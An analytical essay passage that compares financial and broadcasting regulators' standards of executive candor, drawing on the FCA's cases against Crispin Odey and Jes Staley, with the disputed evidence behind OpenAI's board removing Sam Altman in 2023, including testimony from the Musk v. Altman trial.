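The FCA's case against the hedge fund manager Crispin Odey goes further, because the regulator treated his conduct toward his own firm's governing body as a matter of fitness. Odey founded Odey Asset Management in 1991 and owned about three-quarters of the group. Its partners had given control of the business to an executive committee that did much of what a board does, since it could overrule fund managers and remove Odey from the firm.

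In 2020 two employees accused Odey of sexual harassment. According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025), the committee investigated and found many other allegations dating back to 2003, including one of sexual assault. Odey admitted some inappropriate contact and comments but denied or did not recall most of the allegations. Ward-Brennan reported in *Crispin Odey loses appeal to overturn lifetime financial services ban* (2026) that he has always denied sexual assault. The committee gave him a final written warning in February 2021, which he signed.

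That autumn an agency stopped supplying temporary staff to the firm over Odey's alleged behavior toward one of its workers. The committee called a disciplinary hearing and told him it could not rule out dismissing him. When one member refused to drop the hearing, Odey told him he was fired. The member answered that Odey would have to remove the committee to stop it, and Odey replied, "Okay, well that's what I'll do." On December 24, 2021, he used his majority shareholding to remove the committee and make himself its only member. He then postponed the hearing indefinitely, saying he could not conduct it impartially. He appointed new members in January but removed them in March after they disagreed with him about how to proceed. According to the FCA, the hearing took place in November 2022, nearly a year late.

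In March 2025 the FCA decided to ban him and fine him £1,835,200. It concluded that he had deliberately obstructed the disciplinary process and shown reckless disregard for the firm's governance. By leaving himself as the sole decision-maker, he had also caused the firm to break a rule requiring at least two people to manage it.

The FCA separately accused him of a lack of candor. In a letter to the firm's members, Odey had blamed "undue pressure" from the FCA and said he needed to take control so that he could challenge the regulator in court. The FCA said that it had applied no such pressure, that he could have sued without removing the committee, and that he never sued. When its investigators interviewed him, he gave other reasons: that the committee could not be fair, that any breach of the warning was technical, and that investors were benefiting from his strong performance. The FCA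 found these no more convincing, because he had accepted the warning without appealing, had told the firm's investigators that the process was "very good", and had not mentioned investors' returns as a reason in his letter.

Odey challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal. According to Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal considers Crispin Odey's case* (2026), he argued that the FCA had a "hostile animus" toward him and had prejudged its investigation, and that he had acted to save the firm, not himself. But City AM reported from the hearing that a former partner, Lord Roborough, rejected his claim that the FCA had directly pressured the firm's executives to find against him.

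The tribunal ruled against Odey on September 14, 2026, leaving his ban in place. *Crispin Odey fails to overturn FCA ban* (Brearley, 2026) reports that the tribunal upheld all five of the FCA's allegations, agreed that he had lacked candor toward the firm, its clients, its investors and the FCA, and found that he had threatened the regulator's staff. Ward-Brennan wrote that the tribunal had also upheld the £1.8 million fine, but Brearley reported the next day that it had cut the fine to £1.53 million. Odey could appeal again only with permission and only on a point of law.

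Odey made little secret of removing the committee, since he told one of its members that he would. He lacked candor mostly when he explained himself afterward. The case therefore shows that an executive can fail a regulator's fitness test by stopping a governing body from doing its job and then giving false reasons for doing so, but it does not establish that any lie to a board makes an executive unfit.

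The Odey case also shows that a firm needs less reason than a regulator to remove someone. The FCA said that Odey wanted to keep his place unless he was judged unfit, but that the firm could remove him on "far wider grounds". The committee had already applied both standards in its 2021 warning, when it judged him fit to work in finance but said that further misconduct would probably lead to his removal.

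An executive who controls the votes can replace the people in the company who are supposed to hold them to account, but Odey could not have dismissed the FCA however many shares he held.

### Whether candor toward a board is a private matter

One could still argue that lying to a board is a matter for the employer. The directors chose the executive, can dismiss them and can sometimes recover money. They may also prefer a quiet exit to a long dispute. Shareholders sued McDonald's directors for, among other things, letting Easterbrook leave without cause, but the court dismissed their claims in March 2023 (Sherry, 2023). If every accusation of dishonesty could lead to a ban, directors could use that threat against executives in ordinary disputes.

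The FCA accepts part of this argument. It told a parliamentary committee in a letter that it was not an alternative to a firm's disciplinary process or an employment tribunal, and that it could act only to advance its statutory objectives. Clifford Chance noted that the tribunal in *Frensham* required the FCA to distinguish failures of personal integrity from professional ones. But that distinction gives little protection to an executive who misleads directors, because briefing the board is part of the job.

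An employer can reasonably forgive a lie that harmed only the employer. This argument for letting a board forgive its chief executive is weakest when the board is the only overseer with access. If the chief executive of a frontier developer hides a dangerous test result on an unreleased model, the directors are probably the only people outside management who can insist on an answer. If they forgave the lie, they would be doing so on behalf of people who never learned about the danger.

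If only a few people heard what the chief executive told the board, outsiders cannot easily check the directors' account or tell a justified dismissal from a power struggle. The public would therefore gain more from an independent examination of the accusation than from treating the board's verdict as final. Unlike a British bank's board, a frontier AI developer's board does not have to report such a dismissal to a regulator.

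## The grounds for removing OpenAI's chief executive and the evidence for them

OpenAI's directors never published a list of what they thought Altman had kept from them. Most of what outsiders know about their reasons came out later, much of it in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and he also wanted the court to remove Altman. His lawyers questioned under oath several of the people behind the 2023 dismissal.

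### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a company that could take outside money but capped investors' profits. Microsoft owned a minority stake and employees had a stake through a holding company, but neither could vote a director out. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted in its report on her testimony that the structure only worked if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

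Three directors resigned during the year, leaving six: Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair), and the outside directors McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, so four votes were now enough. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

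On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which had received little notice of the dismissal, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. The directors gave in on November 21, and Altman returned the next day. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined.

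The employees' letter is poor evidence about whether Altman had been candid. The board had given no examples, so most signers could not judge the accusation. They also had money at stake, because the turmoil threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

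Sutskever signed the letter too, three days after helping to fire Altman. He told the jury in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. He could have wanted Altman back for that reason and still believed the accusation.

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer seemed to be looking for other motives behind the dismissal. Sutskever recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also recalled discussions that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, but practical obstacles soon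 ended it. By his account, the talks took place after the dismissal, and he had wanted Altman gone but opposed the merger. Both points count against the possibility that the board used candor as a pretext for handing OpenAI to a competitor.

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

Altman has answered the accusations mostly in general terms. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also said there had been "misunderstandings", and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." That last answer is about his intentions, so it could be true even if the directors had received wrong or incomplete information.

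The earliest episode is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice and learned about the product on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director who resigned in 2023, testified similarly at the trial. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quoted her saying the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reported her saying the concern came from "the entire board".

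Both women know first-hand what Altman did or did not tell them. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner, who has no comparable connection to Musk, made the same complaint two years earlier.

An omission leaves few written records, so this accusation rests largely on the directors' memories. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free research preview, so Altman may simply have misjudged what the directors wanted to be told, which would fit his talk of misunderstandings.

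Toner also said that Altman presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She has first-hand knowledge of what he told her, and nobody disputes that he was the legal owner. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. A securities filing that spring recorded the transfer of control to someone else.

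How much the directors knew remains unclear. If OpenAI is right about the money, Altman had little to gain by hiding his ownership. But the directors were relying on his independence and could reasonably have expected him to tell them that he legally owned a fund with OpenAI's name on it. Molo raised a related point at the trial when he challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI.

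Zilis also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion Energy, a nuclear energy startup in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She said the idea "felt super out of left field". But the two men had told the board about their investments, so this was a disagreement about a business decision, not further evidence of a lack of candor.

### Safety approvals and the lawyers' opinion

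In the same 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of giving the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. She was on the board, so she knows what he told her. Whether it was inaccurate depends on what had happened inside the company, and OpenAI's approval records would be better evidence of that than her memory.

One of those processes was review by the deployment safety board (DSB), an internal body that examines models before release. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman. Press accounts of McCauley's testimony differ on whether the release in India involved GPT-4 or a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, so it is unclear whether the witnesses were describing one episode or two.

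The most specific accusation is that Altman falsely told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Murati testified that he told her this, and when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "No." *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) also reports her answer.

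Murati heard first-hand what Altman told her, but not what the lawyers had told him. She testified that after speaking to Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Kwon would be the best witness on whether his department had given such advice and whether Altman could have misunderstood it.

Before the dismissal, Sutskever wrote a memo for the outside directors with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The screenshots in that section all came from Murati, so the section records her evidence from 2023 but does not independently confirm it. Sutskever never spoke to Jason Kwon about the matter. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position, though at the time he thought he did.

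OpenAI's lawyer had asked about both points, presumably because an answer favorable to Altman would make the episode look less serious. But Altman could have misstated the legal advice even if the DSB went on to review the model, and the model could have skipped review because of an honest misunderstanding of the lawyers' advice.

McCauley testified about the same episode, presumably repeating what others had told her, since the conversation was between Altman and Murati. Altman denied being dishonest but, ABC7 News reported, said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations.

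The jury also heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer helps show what a nonprofit's directors should expect, but it is not evidence that Altman acted this way, because Schizer was relying on the lawyer's account. He estimated his fee so far at $300,000 to $375,000.

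### The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI. When lawyers asked Sutskever about it two years later, he could not remember the criticism, but he remembered that she had praised Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and supported the idea at least at one point.

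Altman is accused of misrepresenting directors' views to one another while trying to get Toner removed from the board. Toner said in her 2024 interview that he had started lying to other directors to push her out. If so, this would be close to the hypothetical case of a chief executive who tells each director something different to win a vote.

These conversations were about Toner and did not include her, so she probably learned of them from colleagues who compared what Altman had told them. The directors Altman spoke to, including Sutskever, would be better witnesses. If Altman told another director that Sutskever wanted Toner to leave, Sutskever's deposition shows that this was true at least for a time. The deposition does not support anything Altman may have said about McCauley or D'Angelo.

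Altman's general denial covers this accusation too. A private conversation about whether a colleague should resign is easy to misunderstand, because one person might say the paper was a bad idea and the other might hear support for removing the colleague who wrote it. A message in which Altman attributed a view to a director, together with that director's own account from the time, would be much stronger evidence than anyone's recollection years later.

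### Sutskever's 52-page memo

Toner told the jury that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She and Sutskever had not had much contact in 2023 until then. After some discussion, the outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request.

Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. He wrote on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever testified that this was his view at the time and that he thought dismissing Altman was the right response. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

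He sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This secrecy meant that nobody who could contradict the memo had a chance to do so before the directors acted on it.

Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written:

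| Subject | Sutskever's source | Person he did not consult |
|---|---|---|
| How Altman left Y Combinator, a startup investor he once ran | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
| What the lawyers thought about the DSB | Murati's screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman's alleged retaliation for Murati's criticism | Material from Murati, including her review of him | Diane Yoon, who had attended some of their meetings |
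| How Brockman left an earlier employer | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman's plans for running the company | What Altman told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki | |

Sutskever wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors". The claim had passed through at least two people before it reached the directors, and Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders, publicly denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman. A director who didn't know where the claim came from could have taken it as evidence of a habit going back years. Sutskever could have checked it by talking to Lightcap.

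Asked why he had not spoken to any of these people, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to others, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they had and could not recall discussing it with them.

The last row of the table is different because Sutskever witnessed part of what it describes. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, though he had direct knowledge only of what Altman told him. Sutskever also had a personal stake in the outcome, because Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at OpenAI that October. When the lawyer questioning him asked whether he had perceived the conflicting statements as lying, Sutskever's own lawyer cut off the questioning.

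Some of the memo had little to do with honesty. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions set by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them. Avoiding a hard decision may make a chief executive a poor manager, but it doesn't require deceiving anyone.

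Sutskever did not retract the memo. Asked about the DSB episode, he said he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought secondhand information could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation". He said of the dismissal that "the process was rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

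His trial testimony, as reported by RTÉ, differs slightly from his deposition on timing. He told the jury he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. In the deposition he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked. Both accounts could be true if he had kept notes earlier. But examples picked out over a year of searching would prove less, as with the broadcasters who searched their rivals' records.

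Ilya Sutskever had financial reasons both to criticize OpenAI and to protect it. He now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but in October 2025 he still had a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. The stake and the fees gave him reasons to go easy on the company, but he still confirmed under oath that he had accused its chief executive of lying.

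### Murati's account and her support for Altman

Murati's sworn testimony about her own dealings with Altman fills some of the gaps. She said she was concerned that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", and testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. When lawyers asked whether by the fall of 2023 she saw him as candid with her, she answered, "Not always," Dupré reported. She also agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against each other.

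The chief technology officer's sworn testimony is stronger evidence than the memo on the same points, because she had the conversations herself. But it is still mostly about what Altman told his executives, while the board's public statement was about his communications with the board. Directors get much of their information from executives, so a false report to her about a safety review could easily reach the board through her. Still, she could have found him unreliable as a boss even if everything he told the directors was accurate.

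According to Khaleej Times, Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She described her criticism as "completely management related".

Murati's evidence against Altman is compatible with her support for him, since she could have believed both that he misled people and that firing him so suddenly would do more damage. She may have handed over screenshots in the hope that the board would make him behave better, without asking for his dismissal. It is less clear how much she knew about Sutskever's plans. He thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo but did not definitely remember doing so. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought that Murati's records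 "mostly confuse her own story".

Murati left OpenAI and now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she too has a commercial interest in how people see Altman. But the screenshots date from before she left, so she probably didn't make up her complaints to help her new business.

Molo could name four people who had accused Altman, under oath, of dishonesty, but their accusations were not all independent. On the DSB claim, Sutskever relied entirely on Murati, and he was one of the outside directors' main sources, so their agreement is mostly Murati's account repeated. Fewer people on Molo's list made the ChatGPT accusation, but it has more independent support, since several people were on the board at the time and knew what Altman had told them.

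### What the WilmerHale review found

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two members' independence. The firm started work in December 2023, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. It therefore saw far more of the evidence than the jury in Musk's case or anyone else outside OpenAI.

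OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the board's November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners.

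The finding about the statement helps the old directors only by showing that they gave their real reasons. They could have honestly believed that Altman had misled them and been wrong. The summary contains no finding on whether he had been candid, and it does not discuss the ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund or the other episodes.

Safety was not a reason for the dismissal, although several of the accusations involve safety reviews. A director can think a model is safe and still object to being told something false about who approved it. On that reading, the directors were worried about the quality of the reports they received, as McCauley and Toner also said at the trial.

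WilmerHale criticized the board for acting on an "abridged timeframe", without warning important stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever also called the process rushed, and Murati's request for a fuller justification suggests that the directors had not fully justified the dismissal even to the person they had put in charge.

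The firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that the directors did not have to fire him. They could still have had good grounds for doing so, though Altman's supporters could read the finding as clearing him. The finding also does not confirm that the grounds were good, because a board's discretion is wide enough to cover a mistaken decision.

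The new board unanimously backed Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his seat on it. The directors also strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report problems. Both changes would help a future board that suspected it was not being fully informed. Publishing WilmerHale's reasoning on each accusation would have helped outsiders more, because they have to rely on a summary released by the company whose chief executive was the subject of the review.

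### What the jury heard and what it decided

At the trial, which began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, jurors watched Toner and McCauley on video. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" for the dismissal. The directors had talked about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Axios had reported a similar explanation from a source close to the board in 2023, so Toner did not invent hers for the trial.

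McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behavior, and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. As a director, she could speak directly about her own loss of trust, but her account of the staff culture relied more on what other people told her.

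A pattern can justify a loss of confidence when no single episode would, because the same innocent explanation becomes less plausible each time. A pattern is also hard to rebut. Altman can explain why he did not mention ChatGPT, or produce a lawyer's email about the DSB, but no document can disprove a general impression. And if several of the episodes came from the same source or turned out to be misunderstandings, counting every episode would overstate the strength of the pattern.

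Altman took the stand on May 12. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." He described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and criticized how the board had handled his removal. WilmerHale and Sutskever, who had little reason to coordinate, both support his complaint about the process.

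On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, which defeats a claim regardless of its merits. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and did not decide the allegations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding on timing.

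The jury therefore did not decide whether Toner, McCauley, Murati or Sutskever was right about Altman's honesty. A verdict on the merits might not have settled that question either. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether its leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. A jury could have ruled for either side on those claims without deciding what Altman told his directors in 2022 and 2023.

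Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling. To revive the case, he would first have to overcome the finding that he sued too late. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, said in comments published by its College of Law that it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see" the underlying issues.

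## Whether those grounds would meet a regulator's standard

A regulator would have to answer, separately for each accusation, the question that the jury in Musk's lawsuit never reached. No regulator approves the chief executives of AI companies, so applying British and American rules to Altman is a thought experiment in which OpenAI's board stands in for the supervisor that those rules protect.

### Five questions for each accusation

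The FCA's formal case against Jes Staley provides a useful template. According to the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), a ruling on procedure before his trial, the FCA alleged that Barclays' letter contained two inaccurate statements, that they were material to what it had asked, and that Staley knew it would rely on them and might be misled. Extended to cover silence, that gives five questions:

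1. Did the executive make a statement or have a duty to speak?
2. Was the audience a supervisor?
3. Was the statement false, or the silence misleading?
4. Was the fact material, meaning that it could have affected the supervisor's decision?
5. What did the executive know at the time?

Whether the executive was aware of a risk of misleading the regulator often decides the case. Staley's lawyer argued that the FCA's case would fail if Staley had not been aware of any such risk.

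In the table, "supported" means someone with first-hand knowledge backs the point and nobody has specifically contradicted it. "Disputed" means the point has competing explanations, and "unknown" means the public evidence does not settle it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied misleading anyone in the company. That denial applies to every row.

| Accusation | Statement or duty to speak | Audience a supervisor | False or misleading | Material | Knew it misled |
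|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not tell the board about ChatGPT | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| Did not disclose owning the Startup Fund | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Misdescribed safety processes | Supported | Yes | Unknown | Supported | Unknown |
| Misstated the lawyers' view on DSB review | Supported | No, an executive | Supported | Supported | Disputed |
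| Misstated directors' views about Toner | Disputed | Yes | Unknown | Supported | Unknown |
| Told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting plans | Supported | Partly, since Sutskever was a director | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The public evidence does not establish that Altman knowingly made a false statement to an audience that included a director. The best evidence of a false statement concerns what he allegedly told an employee about the lawyers' opinion.

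The Startup Fund accusation could depend on a few documents. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund and controlled it only temporarily. He said he could hold that position without adverse tax consequences because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted to get started quickly. Both explanations could be true. A regulator would ask for the tax advice and for whatever the directors received when OpenAI set up the fund. If the directors' papers named Altman as the owner, the accusation would be much weaker.

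### The lawyers' opinion on safety review

Murati can answer the first question herself, because she says Altman told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the DSB.

Murati's evidence that this was false comes from checking with Jason Kwon. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) quotes her as finding "misalignment" between the two men, whose accounts were "not the same thing". That is milder than calling Altman a liar, though she also said he had not been telling the truth. The mismatch could mean that Kwon's department had advised the opposite, had given a qualified answer that Altman simplified, or had given no opinion.

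To be safe, Murati made sure the model went through the DSB. The alleged falsehood was material even though the review went ahead, because the model might not have been reviewed if she had believed Altman.

There is much less evidence of what Altman knew. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Kwon had been "disturbed by his discussions with Sam about this", apparently referring to something in Sutskever's memo. If Kwon and Altman had discussed the matter directly, an innocent misunderstanding would be less likely. But Sutskever had heard this only from Murati.

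A British tribunal could find recklessness if Altman knew he had not established the lawyers' view but presented it as settled. The FCC would have to find that he meant to deceive, which it could infer if Kwon had clearly told him that the model needed review. Without evidence from Kwon or messages from the time, neither finding would be reliable.

### Whether misleading an executive counts

Murati was not a supervisor, but American broadcasting law has a close precedent for that problem. Maria Ochoa, a sales manager at a radio station in Charlotte, North Carolina, applied for a license to run a new station in Lenoir. She promised to leave her job, move there and manage the new station full time, which gave her an advantage over her rivals. At the FCC's hearing, she testified that she had told her colleagues about this plan, but four of them testified that she had told them she would stay.

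When the judge confronted her, Ochoa conceded that she had played down the plan because she wanted to keep her job if the application failed. The FCC disqualified her, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Maria M. Ochoa v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996). She lost because she misled the hearing about what she had told her colleagues. The FCC's review board had stressed that it did not matter whether she had been truthful with the colleagues themselves. The judge told her that there might have been no second hearing session if she had admitted at the start that she had played down the plan.

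By that reasoning, misleading Murati would not be a lack of candor toward a supervisor, but repeating the falsehood to the directors or lying to them about the conversation would be. There is no public evidence that Altman did either.

British financial rules are broader, since misleading a colleague can breach the duty to act with integrity. Under those rules, the DSB accusation would be relevant to fitness as a question of honesty at work rather than openness with the regulator. The DSB reviewed models and had no authority over the chief executive, so it is a stretch to argue that it was a supervisor Altman was trying to get around.

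The episode would still be useful evidence about candor toward the board, because a chief executive who misstates legal advice to avoid an internal check might do the same to avoid the directors' scrutiny. An investigator would want to know whether the directors ever received the false account, and whether Altman knew that they had.

### The ChatGPT launch as a case of silence

The FCA requires senior managers to disclose what it would reasonably expect to hear. Under a similar rule for boards, the ChatGPT case would depend on whether Altman should have realized in November 2022 that the directors would expect to hear about the launch. Knowing whether the board had ever asked for notice of new products would help a great deal in deciding that.

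Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Her lack of surprise supports the accusation of a pattern. But it also suggests that the directors had put up with being poorly informed, which would make it easier for Altman to say he did not know they expected to hear about this launch.

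An investigator would also need to resolve some details in the testimony. According to Slashdot, Toner testified that she first became aware of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. That is compatible with seeing screenshots on Twitter, but a cross-examiner would ask which came first. Zilis's evidence is less consistent. Robertson and her colleagues noted that Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer remarked sarcastically on her recovered memories.

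When Zilis said the entire board had been concerned, she cannot have meant it literally, because Altman was on the board. So were Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI and presumably knew about the launch. The investigator would have to ask why neither told the outside directors, and whether everyone at the company thought the product too minor to mention.

Even if Altman should have said something, his silence would show only that he broke a duty to disclose. To find a lack of integrity, a British tribunal would need evidence that he saw a risk of misleading the directors, and the FCC would need evidence that he kept quiet to deceive them. The directors' reaction matters more for judging any later silence, including any about the release in India.

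### How the FCA would have to proceed

The FCA can open an investigation without first hearing from the executive. Staley complained that it did this in December 2019, after JPMorgan had told the FCA about emails between him and Epstein and the FCA had used its legal powers to obtain them. He thought he and Barclays should have had a chance to explain first. The Upper Tribunal does not rule on how the FCA conducts its investigations, so the main protections apply before the FCA makes its decision.

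The FCA's *DEPP 2 Annex 1 Warning notices and decision notices under the Act* gives the power to impose a ban to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, which is separate from the investigators. FCA staff recommend a warning notice, and the committee decides whether to issue one and settles its wording. The executive can then see the evidence the FCA relied on and, with some exceptions, other material that might undermine its case. Staley responded in writing and in person.

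If the committee still wants a ban, it issues a decision notice with its reasons. *Part XXVI Notices* (2018), part of the Financial Services and Markets Act, also requires the notice to explain any right to see further material and how to take the case to the tribunal. Anyone else the notice criticizes has rights too, as Brockman would if a notice about Altman criticized him.

The tribunal hears the evidence afresh. The FCA prepared statements from seven witnesses for Staley's case, including Barclays' chairman and the lawyer who had helped write the letter. Staley wanted to explain his state of mind in his own words before facing questions, but the tribunal refused, saying that cross-examination would test his written statement well enough. The tribunal also considers documents from the time generally more reliable than witnesses' memories, and it expects the FCA to call relevant evidence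 even if it might clear the accused.

The FCA does not always convince a tribunal that someone lacked integrity, though it can appeal. In the *Seiler* case in 2023, the tribunal rejected the FCA's finding that three people at the private bank Julius Baer had acted recklessly and lacked integrity, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported. The tribunal criticized the FCA for calling witnesses who were only peripherally involved in the events and leaving out others who might have known more. A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision* (2025) describes another case, in which the FCA largely won an appeal against a ruling that it had failed to show that a chief executive, Mr. Markou, lacked integrity.

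Staley's case took five and a half years from the start of the investigation to the tribunal's ruling. But he resigned days after the FCA sent him its preliminary conclusions, long before anyone heard his defense.

### Proof and second-hand evidence

In a contested misconduct case, the FCA must prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely true than not. This is much easier than proving a crime. According to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Abi Fol Consulting Ltd v FCA*, the FCA refused a firm's application in 2015 because it thought a Mr. Ladele had probably taken part in fraud, although a criminal court had acquitted him. He denied taking part and challenged the refusal.

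An applicant is in a weaker position than someone who already has approval. The FCA can refuse an applicant because it is not satisfied that the person is fit. If Altman had applied to run a British bank in 2024, the FCA might have refused him over unresolved doubts about his candor, even if it could not have proved any of the accusations. Similarly, under the US Communications Act, the FCC has the burden of proof when it tries to revoke a broadcasting license, while an applicant usually has to show that it deserves one.

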